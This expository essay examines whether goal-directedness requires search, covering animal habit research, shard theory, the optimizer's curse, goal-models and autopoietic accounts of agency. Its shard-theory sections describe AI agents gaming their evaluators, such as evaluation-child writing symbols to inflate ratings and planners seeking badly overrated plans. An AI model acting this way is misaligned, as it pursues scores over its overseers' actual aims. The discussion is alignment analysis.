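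This does not mean that people lack habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to act very quickly, but followed the current goal when they had more time. The stored response was present in both cases, but people could override it if they had a little time to prepare.

### Two systems in one choice

Devaluation usually happens once, at the end of training. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that repeats a similar test many times. Seventeen people did 201 trials each in a brain scanner. On each trial they chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to one pair of options (say, pink) 70% of the time and to another pair (blue) otherwise. B had the opposite odds. They then chose one option from the pair they reached, and that option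 either paid money or did not. The chances of payment drifted slowly, so there was always something new to learn.

Unusual trials are the most informative. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue pair and wins. The update rule raises the value of A because a reward followed it, which makes A more likely next time. A planner would be more likely to choose B, because B is more likely to lead to the blue pair.

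People did some of each. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the route had been a common or a rare one. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that combines planned and stored values:

Q(a) = w × Q_planned(a) + (1 − w) × Q_stored(a)

The median weight on planning, w, was 0.39, with the remaining 0.61 on stored values. For the middle half of the participants, w ranged from 0.29 to 0.59.

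If the mouse mixed its two estimates in these proportions, the left arm would score 0.39 × 0 + 0.61 × 8 = 4.88 just after the cheese became worthless, and the right arm 0.39 × 2.8 + 0.61 × 5.8 = 4.63. The mouse would still narrowly prefer the left arm, but it would go right if the weight on planning were above 0.44. Its turn to the left would therefore show only that planning had too little influence on this choice, and the mouse could still have a world model.

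The weights also depend on the task. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan and that a newer version rewards planning more. The 39% figure comes from 17 people doing one task, so it doesn't measure the share of human behaviour that involves planning.

### What psychologists mean by "goal-directed"

Psychologists who run these experiments call an animal's action "goal-directed" only if the animal knows what the action causes, currently wants that result, and acts because of both. De Wit and colleagues base the devaluation test on the same two conditions. By this definition, a habit is not goal-directed even if it finds food every day.

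The definition requires an agent to know what its action causes and to want the result. The knowledge is the part related to search, since a planner gets it from its world model. Wanting the result is closer to what people mean by caring. Without both, a rat has no reason to press a lever for sugar.

A problem with either part can make an animal fail the test. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Some rats got an injection that caused nausea straight after tasting the sugar, and others got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just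 as often.

Drummond and Niv describe a similar result in rats that had eaten their fill. They suggest that the first action was a habit, because planning so far ahead was too demanding. A second experiment by Balleine and colleagues supports another explanation. All the rats became ill after the sugar, and half of them tasted it again before the test. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less than the others. Tasting the sugar should not have changed a stored value for that action. The rats seem to have known all along what the action led to, so their world model was accurate, but their evaluator was out of date until they tasted the sugar and discovered that they now disliked it.

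Balleine and colleagues call this discovery incentive learning. It is not always necessary, since other experiments have found that illness alone can reduce an action, perhaps when the action comes very close to the reward. But it complicates the test on the mouse. A mouse that has eaten too much cheese may need to taste some more before its evaluator lowers the value from 10, and until then it would turn left even if it were planning.

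The definition's requirement that the animal care about the outcome is also fairly weak. It requires only a current evaluation of the outcome, which an afternoon's illness can reverse. Someone who thinks caring is a lasting concern that determines what an animal thinks about in the first place would want a stronger requirement.

### Does a goal require a world model?

The AI researcher Adam Shimi came across the parallel between habits and model-free learning in a textbook, and asked in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* whether AI safety researchers mean the same thing when they call a system goal-directed. Shimi used Rohin Shah's example of two programs that play noughts and crosses identically, one by looking ahead through the possible moves and the other by looking up its move in a giant table. Intuitively, only the first is pursuing a win. If the table holds moves learned from experience,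 the contrast is very close to the one between planning and habit.

Shah agreed that model-based systems are typically goal-directed, but thought powerful model-free ones usually are too. Shah's examples were AlphaZero without its tree search, OpenAI Five (which plays the video game Dota 2) and AlphaStar (which plays StarCraft II). Shah also saw a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed thinking.

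The examples show that a system can behave as though it has a goal without running an explicit planning algorithm. They show less about what happens inside the networks. "Model-free" describes how designers set up a program to learn and choose actions, but training could still have built some prediction into the network. AlphaZero's network is a special case because it learned to imitate the results of a search that did use a model.

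A simpler example from Shah avoids this difficulty. A program that keeps its right hand on the wall can get out of any maze whose walls are all connected. Shah found it hard to see a model in such a program, but still considered it somewhat goal-directed, even if a programmer wrote the rule in. It has the plasticity philosophers look for, since it reaches the exit from many starting points. But it would fail a devaluation test. If a fire broke out beyond the exit, the program would walk into it, because the rule takes no account of what the exit is worth.

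The spectrum fits planners as well, because a planner with a depth limit relies on a stored estimate for everything beyond that limit. AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move, with 20, and with none would be three points on the spectrum. But the two ends can still be very different without a sharp boundary between them, and a test can distinguish the mouse that turns right immediately from the one that needs four visits.

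### When the search took place during training

A policy can be the stored result of an earlier search. Trial and error can produce one by strengthening the ways of acting that earn more reward. A planner can also work out what to do and store the answer. Daw and colleagues raised this possibility for the brain after finding that activity in the ventral striatum, which they had expected to reflect only model-free learning, also reflected planning. They suggested that errors in a planner's predictions might help train the habit system, which could then carry out the planner's choices without further planning.

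If all of a system's search took place during training, it doesn't compare outcomes when it acts, so there is no evaluator to adjust. To send a planning mouse after water instead of cheese, an experimenter only has to lower the value it places on cheese. With a mouse that relies on stored values, the experimenter would have to lower the value of turning left, of entering the corridor that leads to that turn, and of every other action that has gained value from cheese.

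The stored policy also keeps the aim it had when learning stopped. The model-free mouse corrected itself after four visits because it was still learning. A network with the same stored values and fixed parameters would go left every time, unless training had also given it a rule such as "try the other arm after two visits that turn out worse than expected".

Rules of this kind make the devaluation test harder to interpret. If the mouse had often visited the maze after eating its fill of cheese, it could have stored one set of values for when it was hungry and another for when it was full. It would then turn right as soon as it was full, just as a planner would, without predicting anything. The test can reveal planning only when the change is new to the animal. An experimenter who has controlled a rat's training can ensure this fairly easily. It is much harder with a network trained on an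 enormous range of situations, because a case that seems new may resemble something in the training data.

If caring means a concern for an outcome, a stored value is a poor candidate. The mouse's stored value of 8 is attached to turning left and contains no reference to cheese. The mouse can still like cheese, and this liking supplies the reward in the update rule, but it affects the turn only through later learning. In many artificial systems, the program that calculates the reward runs only during training. If such a system really does no run-time search, it may keep producing the outcome it was rewarded for without searching for that outcome or having a working preference for it.

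## Values that direct the search instead of being its target

A reward could strengthen the mouse's thoughts as well as its turn to the left. If the mouse was thinking of cheese, or working out a route to it, just before it found some, learning could make the same thoughts more likely the next time it was hungry. This influence on what the mouse thinks about would be something between a habit and a goal. Two AI alignment researchers, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, have built a theory of human values on this idea.

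They call each of these influences a shard, and the theory is called shard theory. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose summary *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, and the brain credits the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. After enough of these events, the person has a lasting inclination towards friendship that is active in some situations and dormant in others.

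### What a shard does

Turner defines a value as an influence on decisions that operates in certain contexts. "I value doing well at school" means that, in a range of situations, something in the speaker's brain favours plans that lead to learning, good grades and the respect of classmates. The brain need not contain a function that scores every possible future by how well school goes.

Turner imagines that someone who values sweets has thousands of small rules learned from experience. One rule makes them reach for a sweet in front of them. Another gives their planner the subgoal of getting sweets when they are hungry and could get some as part of their current plan. A third makes their mouth water at the word "candy". The first rule is much like a habit, but the second uses run-time search as a tool. The person would still value sweets if their mouth stopped watering, so Turner concludes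 that a value does not have to be exact or complete.

Several shards are often active at once. Turner and Pope compare the way they combine to bidding, with each shard bidding for or against the plans under consideration. One reader noted that this resembles an account of how the lamprey, a parasitic fish, chooses what to do. In that account, different brain regions promote different actions, such as mating or fleeing, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest through. Another reader complained that most of what is true in shard theory already existed in older research under other names. Even if that is right, the older research doesn't establish the details of how shards guide planning, and Turner calls his own account of them speculative.

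In the standard planning loop, the agent's values affect planning when the evaluator scores predicted outcomes. Shards could affect every step, including whether the mouse starts to plan, which plans it thinks of and when it gives up on a plan. The planner that printed a route to the cheese and then stopped had nothing like shards to make it start planning again.

### Two children

Turner explains why this matters with a story about a mother whose child has been getting into trouble at school. Suppose she can choose what he cares about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. Turner calls the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child.

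At first they act alike. Each day evaluation-child thinks of some plans, imagines how his mother would rate them, and picks the highest-rated one, which usually means doing his schoolwork. But his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. He starts to work a little less and spend more time there. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger flaws in the model. In Turner's extreme case, he discovers that writing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at a certain angle makes the model give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9, and he writes the symbols because he wants high ratings.

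Value-child has no reason to do this, because writing the symbols isn't hard work. He may be just as clever and plan just as carefully, but he uses his predictions to find out whether he will really be working.

Some readers doubted that a mind like value-child's could exist, so Turner described the child's first morning at school. The child's friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays in the conversation, he will daydream in his maths class and learn less. This prompts him to look for a way out, so he asks a classmate about a homework problem and walks off. His concern about working hard makes him start planning, even though nobody has given him options to compare. An evaluator that only scores plans would have no effect until there was a plan to score.

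### Grader-optimisation

Turner calls evaluation-child a grader-optimiser. In this design, an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Any planner with an evaluator seems to fit this description, so in December 2022 Turner restricted the term to agents whose actor mainly or solely optimises the grader's output. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun has used a grader, but he is not a grader-optimiser. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate most fun.

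The grader can be a function inside the agent, or even a purely mathematical one. The term does not cover grading during training. A trainer might reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond, but we cannot infer from this whether the trained agent pursues diamonds, rewards or something else.

Suppose the mouse's maze gets a third arm, which contains no food or water but has a drug that would make the mouse's evaluator return 20 for anything. The mouse knows what the drug does but has never tried it. If it scores each predicted outcome with its present evaluator, the third arm scores 0, so the mouse goes left for 8. If it instead predicts what its evaluator will return and tries to maximize that number, the third arm scores 20, so the mouse goes there. The two versions of the mouse have the same world model and evaluator but choose differently. An experimenter would have to run this test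 before the mouse tried the drug, because afterwards it might have learned to value the drug itself.

Turner's argument also applies when nobody tampers with the evaluator in this way. The evaluator will still overrate some plans, and a grader-optimiser benefits from finding them.

### How choosing the best score selects for error

Overrated plans cause trouble for ordinary planners too. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans that are all worth 0. Its evaluator is right on average, but each score includes an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution, so about two thirds of the scores lie between −1 and 1. The agent takes the plan with the highest score, which is about 3.2 on average, but the plan is worth 0. The agent picked it because its error was unusually large. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

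The curse gets worse as the number of plans increases. The winning score averages 1.2 with five plans, 2.5 with a hundred and 4.9 with a million. An agent that considers only five plans makes a smaller mistake of the same kind.

Real plans differ in value, so this example leaves out the benefit of searching. Suppose that the true values also follow a standard normal distribution. On average, the top-scoring plan out of five then has a score of about 1.6 and a true value of about 0.8. The top-scoring plan out of 1,000 has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. Half the score is error in both cases, but the wider search still produces a better plan.

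Wider searches become dangerous when the evaluator greatly overrates some plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that the evaluator scores at 100, like the symbols on the blackboard. An agent that considers five random plans has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding such a disaster. With 1,000 plans the chance is nearly 10%, and with 100,000 it is almost certain to find one. An agent that finds one will choose it, since no other plan scores close to 100. Turner objects to a common idealisation of a rational agent, which scores every possible plan and picks the highest, because it will find any plan that the evaluator badly overrates.

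The researchers who described the optimizer's curse also proposed correcting for it by discounting high scores, using what the agent knows about how valuable plans usually are and how large errors usually are. In the example where plans differ in value, halving each score would correct it on average. Turner replies that this knowledge may also be wrong, and that a wide enough search will find the plans for which it is most wrong. For instance, halving the disastrous plan's score to 50 would still leave that plan far ahead of the rest.

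### Deciding where to look

Turner thinks people avoid the worst of this because of how they come up with plans. He sketched a program that values diamonds and starts with a plan to do nothing. It generates five changes at a time, keeps any that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement.

Considering five changes at a time doesn't offer much protection. After 200 rounds the program has considered 1,000 changes and kept only those that beat its score at the time. If the errors are independent, it can end up as badly misled as an agent that compared all 1,000 at once. Rohin Shah makes the related point that when an agent chooses between two or three plans, its safety depends on how it came up with them.

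Turner's case therefore rests mainly on the idea that values also guide what an agent chooses to think about. Suppose an agent that values diamonds can spend its time either improving how it makes them or looking for plans that its own evaluator would wildly overrate. If it understands its own thinking well enough, it can predict that searching for overrated plans will produce few diamonds, so it improves its method instead. Vivek Hebbar, another researcher, suggested that an evaluator could give a low score to the plan "search widely for whatever this evaluator scores highest".

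Participants in the forum discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* disagreed about whether this would work. One described an agent with three networks, which propose actions, predict their effects and estimate how good the results are. Like AlphaZero, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search. The participant argued that its planning module will search for whatever makes the estimate highest, including inputs that make the estimate badly wrong.

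A defender of Turner's view replied that people don't plan this way. Someone who wants a good plan would not pay a stranger to write the most convincing plan possible. If studying geology helped an agent get diamonds during training, it will probably think of geology again, but nothing has rewarded it for looking for flaws in its own concept of a diamond.

The critic then considered fake diamonds that the agent's concept mistakenly includes. If a new way to make them appeared after training, the agent might see it as an excellent way to make diamonds. The defender accepted that the agent could go in that direction but saw no reason to assume it would, since it could go in many others. That is a fair reply to the claim that planning must lead the agent to errors, but it is less reassuring about errors the agent could meet while exploring something it has good reason to explore, such as cheaper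 manufacturing.

### Has the risk only moved?

The mother in Turner's story has to give her son the right value, and Shah points out that she could get it slightly wrong. He imagines an "almost-value-child" who values challenging things that require hard work. This boy takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a trainer who mistakes a picture of a diamond for a real one could reward an agent for producing the picture and so teach it to value pictures. An agent that learned to value pretty, transparent rocks might fill the world with quartz. Such an agent might search just as hard as one trying to trick an evaluator, even though it had no such aim.

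Turner answers that a value doesn't have to be perfect to work. Two people may both care about school, one more for the grades and the other more for the learning, and both will probably do well. A value can also survive the loss of one of the rules behind it. Shah accepts this point about missing rules but says it doesn't address his concern, because an agent that values pictures of diamonds has the wrong target rather than an incomplete value for diamonds.

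A supporter of Turner's view argued that instilling values still leaves designers less to get right. To obtain diamonds from a grader-optimiser, they have to make an actor that cares about the grader's output and also build a grader that no plan can fool. With values, they only have to make an actor that cares about diamonds. Shah replied that both approaches share a deeper difficulty. Trainers who can't tell which of an agent's plans are good are likely to reward the wrong thoughts and instil the wrong value, while trainers who can tell already have a reliable way to grade plans. The supporter suggested that trainers could examine the agent's reasons for a plan instead of predicting its consequences, which Shah accepted as a way of evaluating the plan. By the end they nearly agreed that values had no obvious advantage, although the supporter still found them more promising.

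Shah's objection weakens the claim that agents with values are safer, but it does not show that value-child and evaluation-child work the same way. An agent that wants pictures of diamonds still differs from one that wants high ratings.

### Are values just evaluators?

Shah also questioned whether the mechanisms differ. Turner's diamond program predicts a plan's consequences, scores them by the number of diamonds and looks for changes that raise the score. To Shah this looked like an ordinary planner. A programmer could apparently turn it into a grader-optimiser by having it use the world model to predict a diamond grader's output instead of the number of diamonds.

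Turner replied that the two programs would also come up with different plans. An animal-welfare campaigner and a businessman have spent years learning about different things, so they notice different opportunities rather than scoring the same list of plans differently. Shah agreed with this description but didn't see how it changed the conclusions about safety.

Another reader thought that planning with a world model already captures fairly well what people mean by "caring about things". This reader listed several features that might make such planning safer, including searching near familiar plans, using good heuristics to generate plans and predicting one's own distractions. These features are all matters of degree, and designers could combine them in different ways. Turner still saw a natural division between agents that try to get high evaluations and agents that find highly rated plans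 as a side effect of pursuing something else, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory general definition.

A further comment came close to supplying one. An agent may list plans and use a grader to choose between them, as almost anyone does when they do what seems like a good idea. Or it may represent its own grader in its world model and aim to raise that grader's output, like a hedonist who pursues good feelings for their own sake. Turner found nothing to disagree with in this comment. The mouse that goes left fits the first description, and the mouse that goes for the drug fits the second.

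### Adopting a goal in an unfamiliar place

Shards may have more trouble with new situations. One reader imagined value-child spending a pandemic on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. His lessons are recordings that he can put off indefinitely, and the situations that used to activate his concern for hard work are gone. The reader argued that he could still recognise that he values hard work, make it an explicit goal and plan around the new distractions. Similarly, someone who dislikes spiders might not think of them when betting that they can sleep in a haunted house. If they know they dislike spiders, they can make a rule of checking for them.

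This reader argued that agents increasingly work this way as they mature, with a planner that analyzes their learned inclinations and turns them into goals that apply everywhere. A defender of shards replied that something still has to make value-child adopt the goal and stick to it, and that checking for spiders doesn't affect a person who doesn't mind them. The defender also doubted that brains have a separate planner. In the defender's view, planning consists of the same learned associations with their outputs fed back in as inputs, much as a language model extends a text one piece at a time.

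If there is a general-purpose search of the kind John Wentworth describes, it should be possible to replace its goal without changing the rest of the machinery. If planning is instead made of the same associations as the values, replacing one goal would mean changing many of those associations. People's ability to set themselves new goals fits both views, so deciding between the views requires evidence about the internal workings of brains and networks.

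### Goals without scores

Richard Ngo suggests that a goal may not involve a scoring function. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he describes a goal-model as the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. The idea draws on predictive processing, a theory that treats beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. Beliefs mainly predict what the agent will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what it will do.

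Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A typical utility function uses a few simple features, such as how much of each good people consume, and can score almost any possible world. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a much more detailed idea of how the parts should fit together. They may be unable to say whether a 40% chance of one imperfect cathedral is better than a 60% chance of another, but they can still see what to change next. Ngo compares this with a rocket that corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

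This works best when the agent is already near its goal. A high-school student who wants to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer directly towards it and has to choose between plans. Ngo proposes that people make such choices to maintain an identity, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". In the comments on *On Goal-Models*, someone asks where identities come from, and the answer is that people adopt those that fit their earlier identities, in a process that ultimately goes back to rewards in the brain. This is close to Turner and Pope's account of where shards come from.

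Another comment gives the decision transformer as an example of a program that acts towards a goal without a utility function. The program learns to predict what players do in recorded games, then plays by predicting the actions of a player who goes on to win. It plays reasonably well but does not reliably choose the move most likely to lead to a win, partly because its predictions assume that its future moves will resemble those in the recordings.

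A goal-model would be hard to recognise from a mouse's behaviour at the fork in the maze. Suppose the chance of cheese on the left falls from 0.8 to 0.35. The mouse with the usual evaluator scores the left arm at 3.5 and the right at 5.8, so it goes right. A mouse that has only a detailed model of itself eating cheese might still go left, because cheese is slightly more likely there. But a planner that gave water a value of 0 would go left too. Ngo describes the idea of a goal-model as inchoate and says he doesn't really know what a world model is, so it is unclear how a goal-model would turn a difference between the actual and desired worlds into action.

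### Mechanism or words?

Whether the evaluator in an ordinary planner counts as a "value" depends on how the word is defined. It does under Turner's broad definition, because it influences decisions, and his own diamond program contains something very similar. But the claim that values direct the search can also be about mechanism, with consequences that experiments could test.

If the mouse is the simplest kind of planner and has just eaten more than enough cheese, it still thinks of going left, predicts cheese and rejects the plan. If instead a cheese shard directs its search and fullness makes the shard inactive, the mouse should think of cheese less often. It would turn right in both cases, so the experimenter would have to look at which plans it considered, for example by recording brain activity that represents the two arms. Someone who wanted "caring" to mean more than having a lasting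 evaluator could point to this difference.

AlphaZero has only part of what Turner describes. Its learned move probabilities direct its search, but if a programmer changed the rules so that the checkmated player won, those probabilities would stay the same until further training. The search would still start with moves that suited the old goal, even when it later rejected them.

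## Caring that comes from having to stay alive

Some philosophers and biologists think goals are real in living things and only borrowed in ordinary machines. They reason that a living thing has to keep itself alive, so some outcomes are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching. An experimenter can put a mouse off cheese, but if the mouse stops eating altogether, it dies. A programmer can change what counts as winning for AlphaZero, and nothing happens to the program if it then loses every game. If they are right, an organism has goals before it searches for anything, and search is one of several ways of pursuing them.

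### From metabolism to norms

The philosopher Hans Jonas began by asking what keeps an organism the same individual. Unlike a stone, which continues to exist without doing anything, an organism constantly breaks down and replaces its own material, and it lasts only as long as that activity continues. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes his 1968 conclusion that for metabolism, "to be" is an "intrinsic goal". Jonas also contrasted organisms with artefacts such as a clock, which counts as one thing, and as the same clock from year to year, because people treat it that way. Those people's own identity can't depend on an observer in the same way, because each observer would then need another.

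In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the kind of organisation that does this, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. The reactions in a cell make the molecules that form its membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules close enough together for the reactions to continue. Unlike a car factory, a cell mainly makes itself. Maturana and Varela did not conclude that cells have purposes, but Varela later adopted that view and argued for it with Andreas Weber in 2002.

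Autopoiesis, or self-production, explains why death is a limit for a cell, but not how anything short of death could be worse for it. A cell with plenty of sugar and a cell about to starve are both alive and both producing themselves. To try to fill this gap, Di Paolo (2005) added adaptivity in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. Adaptivity is a system's capacity to register a drift towards the limits of what it can survive and to counteract that drift in time. Researchers in this tradition call these the limits of viability, and call a system precarious if it would fall apart without its own activity.

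The standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Without any map of where the sugar is, it responds to whether the concentration is rising or falling by changing how its flagella rotate, which tends to take it to where there is more. On Di Paolo's account, the sugar matters to the bacterium because the bacterium needs it and regulates its behaviour in response to it.

### Three conditions for agency

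Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a definition. Their first condition is individuality: an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. To find the boundary without relying on an observer's choice, they propose that processes belong to the same system if each depends on at least one of the others, enables at least one of the others, and would run down in isolation.

The second condition is that the system must sometimes be the one that changes how it and its environment affect each other. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, and gravity does most of the work in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference like this:

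dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the agent's state, E is the environment's state, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side influences the other. The third breaks the symmetry because the agent changes some of the conditions, p, during some period T. The diver does this by jumping off the cliff, which replaces solid ground with free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has some choice about what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so the equations still depend partly on the observer's choices.

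The third condition, normativity, requires the agent to act according to a norm that comes from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremor, but the tremor is not an action because it does not follow any norm of theirs. A kitten warmed by its mother gets something it needs, but the mother is the one acting. The bacterium meets all three conditions.

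This definition excludes any system that only optimises a function fixed from outside, and it may also exclude systems with a fixed function built in. Barandiaran and colleagues argue in a footnote that a subsystem which regulates behaviour by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, is really an external constraint on the agent. An evaluator that always gives cheese 10 would be such a subsystem, so a planner built around it would not be an agent, even if it reliably found cheese. The definition also has trouble with some biological cases, such as reflexes, which help an animal survive but work independently of the rest of it. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open the status of reflexes and the question of how a system could be sensitive to norms that arise from its organisation as a whole.

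### Reward as a reduction in need

An evaluator whose scores depended on the state of the body would meet part of this objection. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) give the mathematics of one in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin give each quantity a set point, its ideal level, and define the animal's drive as its distance from all the set points together:

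D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n and m control how steeply drive rises with distance. If something the animal eats or drinks changes its internal state from H to H + K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With a single quantity, n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the deficit. Suppose the mouse is 5 units short of water, so its drive is 25. Drinking one unit reduces the deficit to 4 and the drive to 16, so the drink is worth 9. At a deficit of 1, the same drink reduces the drive from 1 to 0 and is worth 1. At the set point, the drink takes the mouse past its ideal level, raises the drive from 0 to 1, and is worth −1.

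In general, one unit is worth 2d − 1 at a deficit of d. The mouse at the fork valued water at 4, which corresponds to a deficit of 2.5. If its thirst increases to a deficit of 5 while cheese is still worth 10, the left arm still scores 8, but the right arm now scores more:

Right: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.3

The planning mouse now goes right. At a deficit of 1, the right arm would score only 3.7, so the mouse would go left. Its beliefs about the maze and the formula in its evaluator are the same in both cases, and only its body has changed.

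This calculation treats hunger and thirst separately, but in Keramati and Gutkin's formula one need can also reduce the value of meeting another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drink worth 9 to a mouse that is only thirsty is worth about 5.7 to one that is also 5 units short of food. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger suppressed sexual behaviour. The formula also makes the mouse cautious. At a deficit of 5, two units of water are worth 16, so an even chance of two units or none is worth 8 on average, less than the 9 for a certain single unit.

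Their main theorem connects reward with staying healthy. If an agent discounts future rewards, giving later ones less weight, the policy that collects the most reward also minimizes the discounted sum of its drive over time. Without discounting, this no longer holds. A mouse that starts at a deficit of 5 and drinks its fill gains 25. If it first lets the deficit grow to 10, it loses 75 and then gains 100, for the same total of 25, even though it might have died while waiting. If each step's delay reduces a reward by a tenth, waiting is worth −75 + 90 = 15, so drinking immediately is better.

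An agent of this kind can protect itself without any idea of death. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point and took a million steps of one unit each. It never went more than 40 units from the set point. Nothing in the program represented dying, and the agent learned only that moving away from the set point was punishing.

### What the equations leave open

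Keramati and Gutkin's theory supplies an evaluator but doesn't determine how the animal chooses, and they describe both a model-based and a model-free version. In the model-based version, the newly thirsty mouse turns right at once. In the model-free version, a mouse that has never been thirsty in the maze still has its old stored values and turns left. The left arm gives as much reward as before, so the mouse keeps making the mistake until a run of bad luck or some exploration takes it to the water.

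The theory explains why an animal has a reason to start searching, which a planner that only prints its plans lacks. A living body uses up water even when the animal does nothing, so the deficit grows again after every drink. This deficit is a good candidate for what determines when a search begins, and the need to eat helps explain why the evaluator scores cheese so highly. A supporter of the search view can accept both points, because these needs affect behaviour through an evaluator.

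The evaluator's rewards can also fail to match the animal's needs. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach, although both routes satisfied their thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain estimates from taste how much a drink or a meal will help, and treats the estimate as the reward. This would also explain why animals work for saccharin, which contains no calories. To model overeating, they add a bonus T for very tasty food. With T = 4 and the squared drive, the mouse would eat until it was 2 units above its set point. So the animal pursues, moment by moment, something that usually goes with staying alive.

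The equations also don't have to be about staying alive. A programmer could enter a set point for the number of stamps in a drawer, and the same formulas would produce an agent that collects stamps. Some biologists doubt that bodies contain set points at all, and suggest that a stable weight, for example, is just where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. That defends the formula, but it also means that fitting a drive function to an animal doesn't show that the animal's brain computes one. The case for intrinsic goals has to rest on what happens to the animal when its internal state strays too far, which is not part of the mathematics.

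### Does a robot with a battery qualify?

Robots that manage their own energy already exist. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews ways of building artificial agents that monitor and regulate their internal state. One method subtracts a homeostatic cost from the reward for the task:

r = r_task − λ × c_H(v)

The vector v holds internal quantities such as battery charge and motor temperature, c_H is the penalty for letting them leave their preferred range, and λ is the weight on that penalty. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing a room and a penalty of 4 because its battery is low, while returning to the charger scores 0. Finishing scores 6 when λ = 1, so the robot carries on, but −2 when λ = 3, so it goes to recharge.

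Candia-Rivera suggests that such a penalty may prevent success at the task from offsetting a dangerous internal state. Subtracting the penalty from the reward doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough reward for cleaning outweighs any finite penalty. The designer also chose λ, the penalty's weight. If λ were 0, the robot would ignore its battery and stop in the middle of a room, and someone could carry it to the charger. Candia-Rivera accepts that artificial systems have no existential concern.

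On a strict reading of the 2009 definition, the robot fails the first condition. Its charge keeps it moving but does not make its wheels or circuits, which would survive a year without power. The wording also allows a looser reading. Current lets the robot drive, driving to the charger lets it charge, and each process would run down without the other. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the processes need not be chemical and could include loops of sensing and movement. On that reading, the loop might qualify as a very minimal kind of individual, even though the robot's body does not.

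Being able to survive inactive in storage doesn't settle whether a system has needs, either. Tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism and revive years later, and nobody thinks they lack needs when active. A better contrast is how much of a system depends on its own activity. In a mouse, nearly everything does, including the structures that regulate it. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) leave open whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent should mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware intact or its learned abilities in working order.

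### Why should survival make a goal more real?

Natural selection explains how mice came to have an appetite. Jonas and Di Paolo's argument about survival is a separate one, about the present. It would apply just as well to a mouse that came together by accident this morning, because that mouse would still have to eat. This gives their view an advantage over accounts like Ruth Millikan's, on which such a mouse would have no functions.

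But saying that eating is good for the mouse is a further step. A candle flame also depends on its own activity, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, yet few people would say that running out of wax is bad for the flame. Di Paolo can answer that a bacterium acts to counteract a shortage and the flame doesn't. That difference in organisation is real, and it explains why talk of success and failure fits the bacterium better. But it shows only that the bacterium needs sugar if it is to continue. Jonas's argument also requires that ceasing to exist be bad for the bacterium, and the only support for that seems to be that organisms work to continue. Someone who thinks goals are a matter of mechanism can accept all these facts and add that the bacterium has a regulator whose target happens to be something it needs.

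Organisms also do things that their own survival doesn't explain. Pacific salmon stop feeding, swim upriver, spawn and die. Natural selection easily explains this, because the fish leave descendants. But if norms came only from an individual's own survival, the salmon's spawning run would count as a failure, even though it is goal-directed.

### People who give up their lives

A hunger striker can be hungry, understand exactly what will happen and still refuse food. Barandiaran and colleagues can account for this because they don't restrict norms to biological survival. Behaviour may also serve to maintain habits, a coherent way of acting or psychological stability. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could be autonomous identities beyond the organism. On this view, the hunger striker preserves an identity as someone who doesn't give in, even though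 this harms the body.

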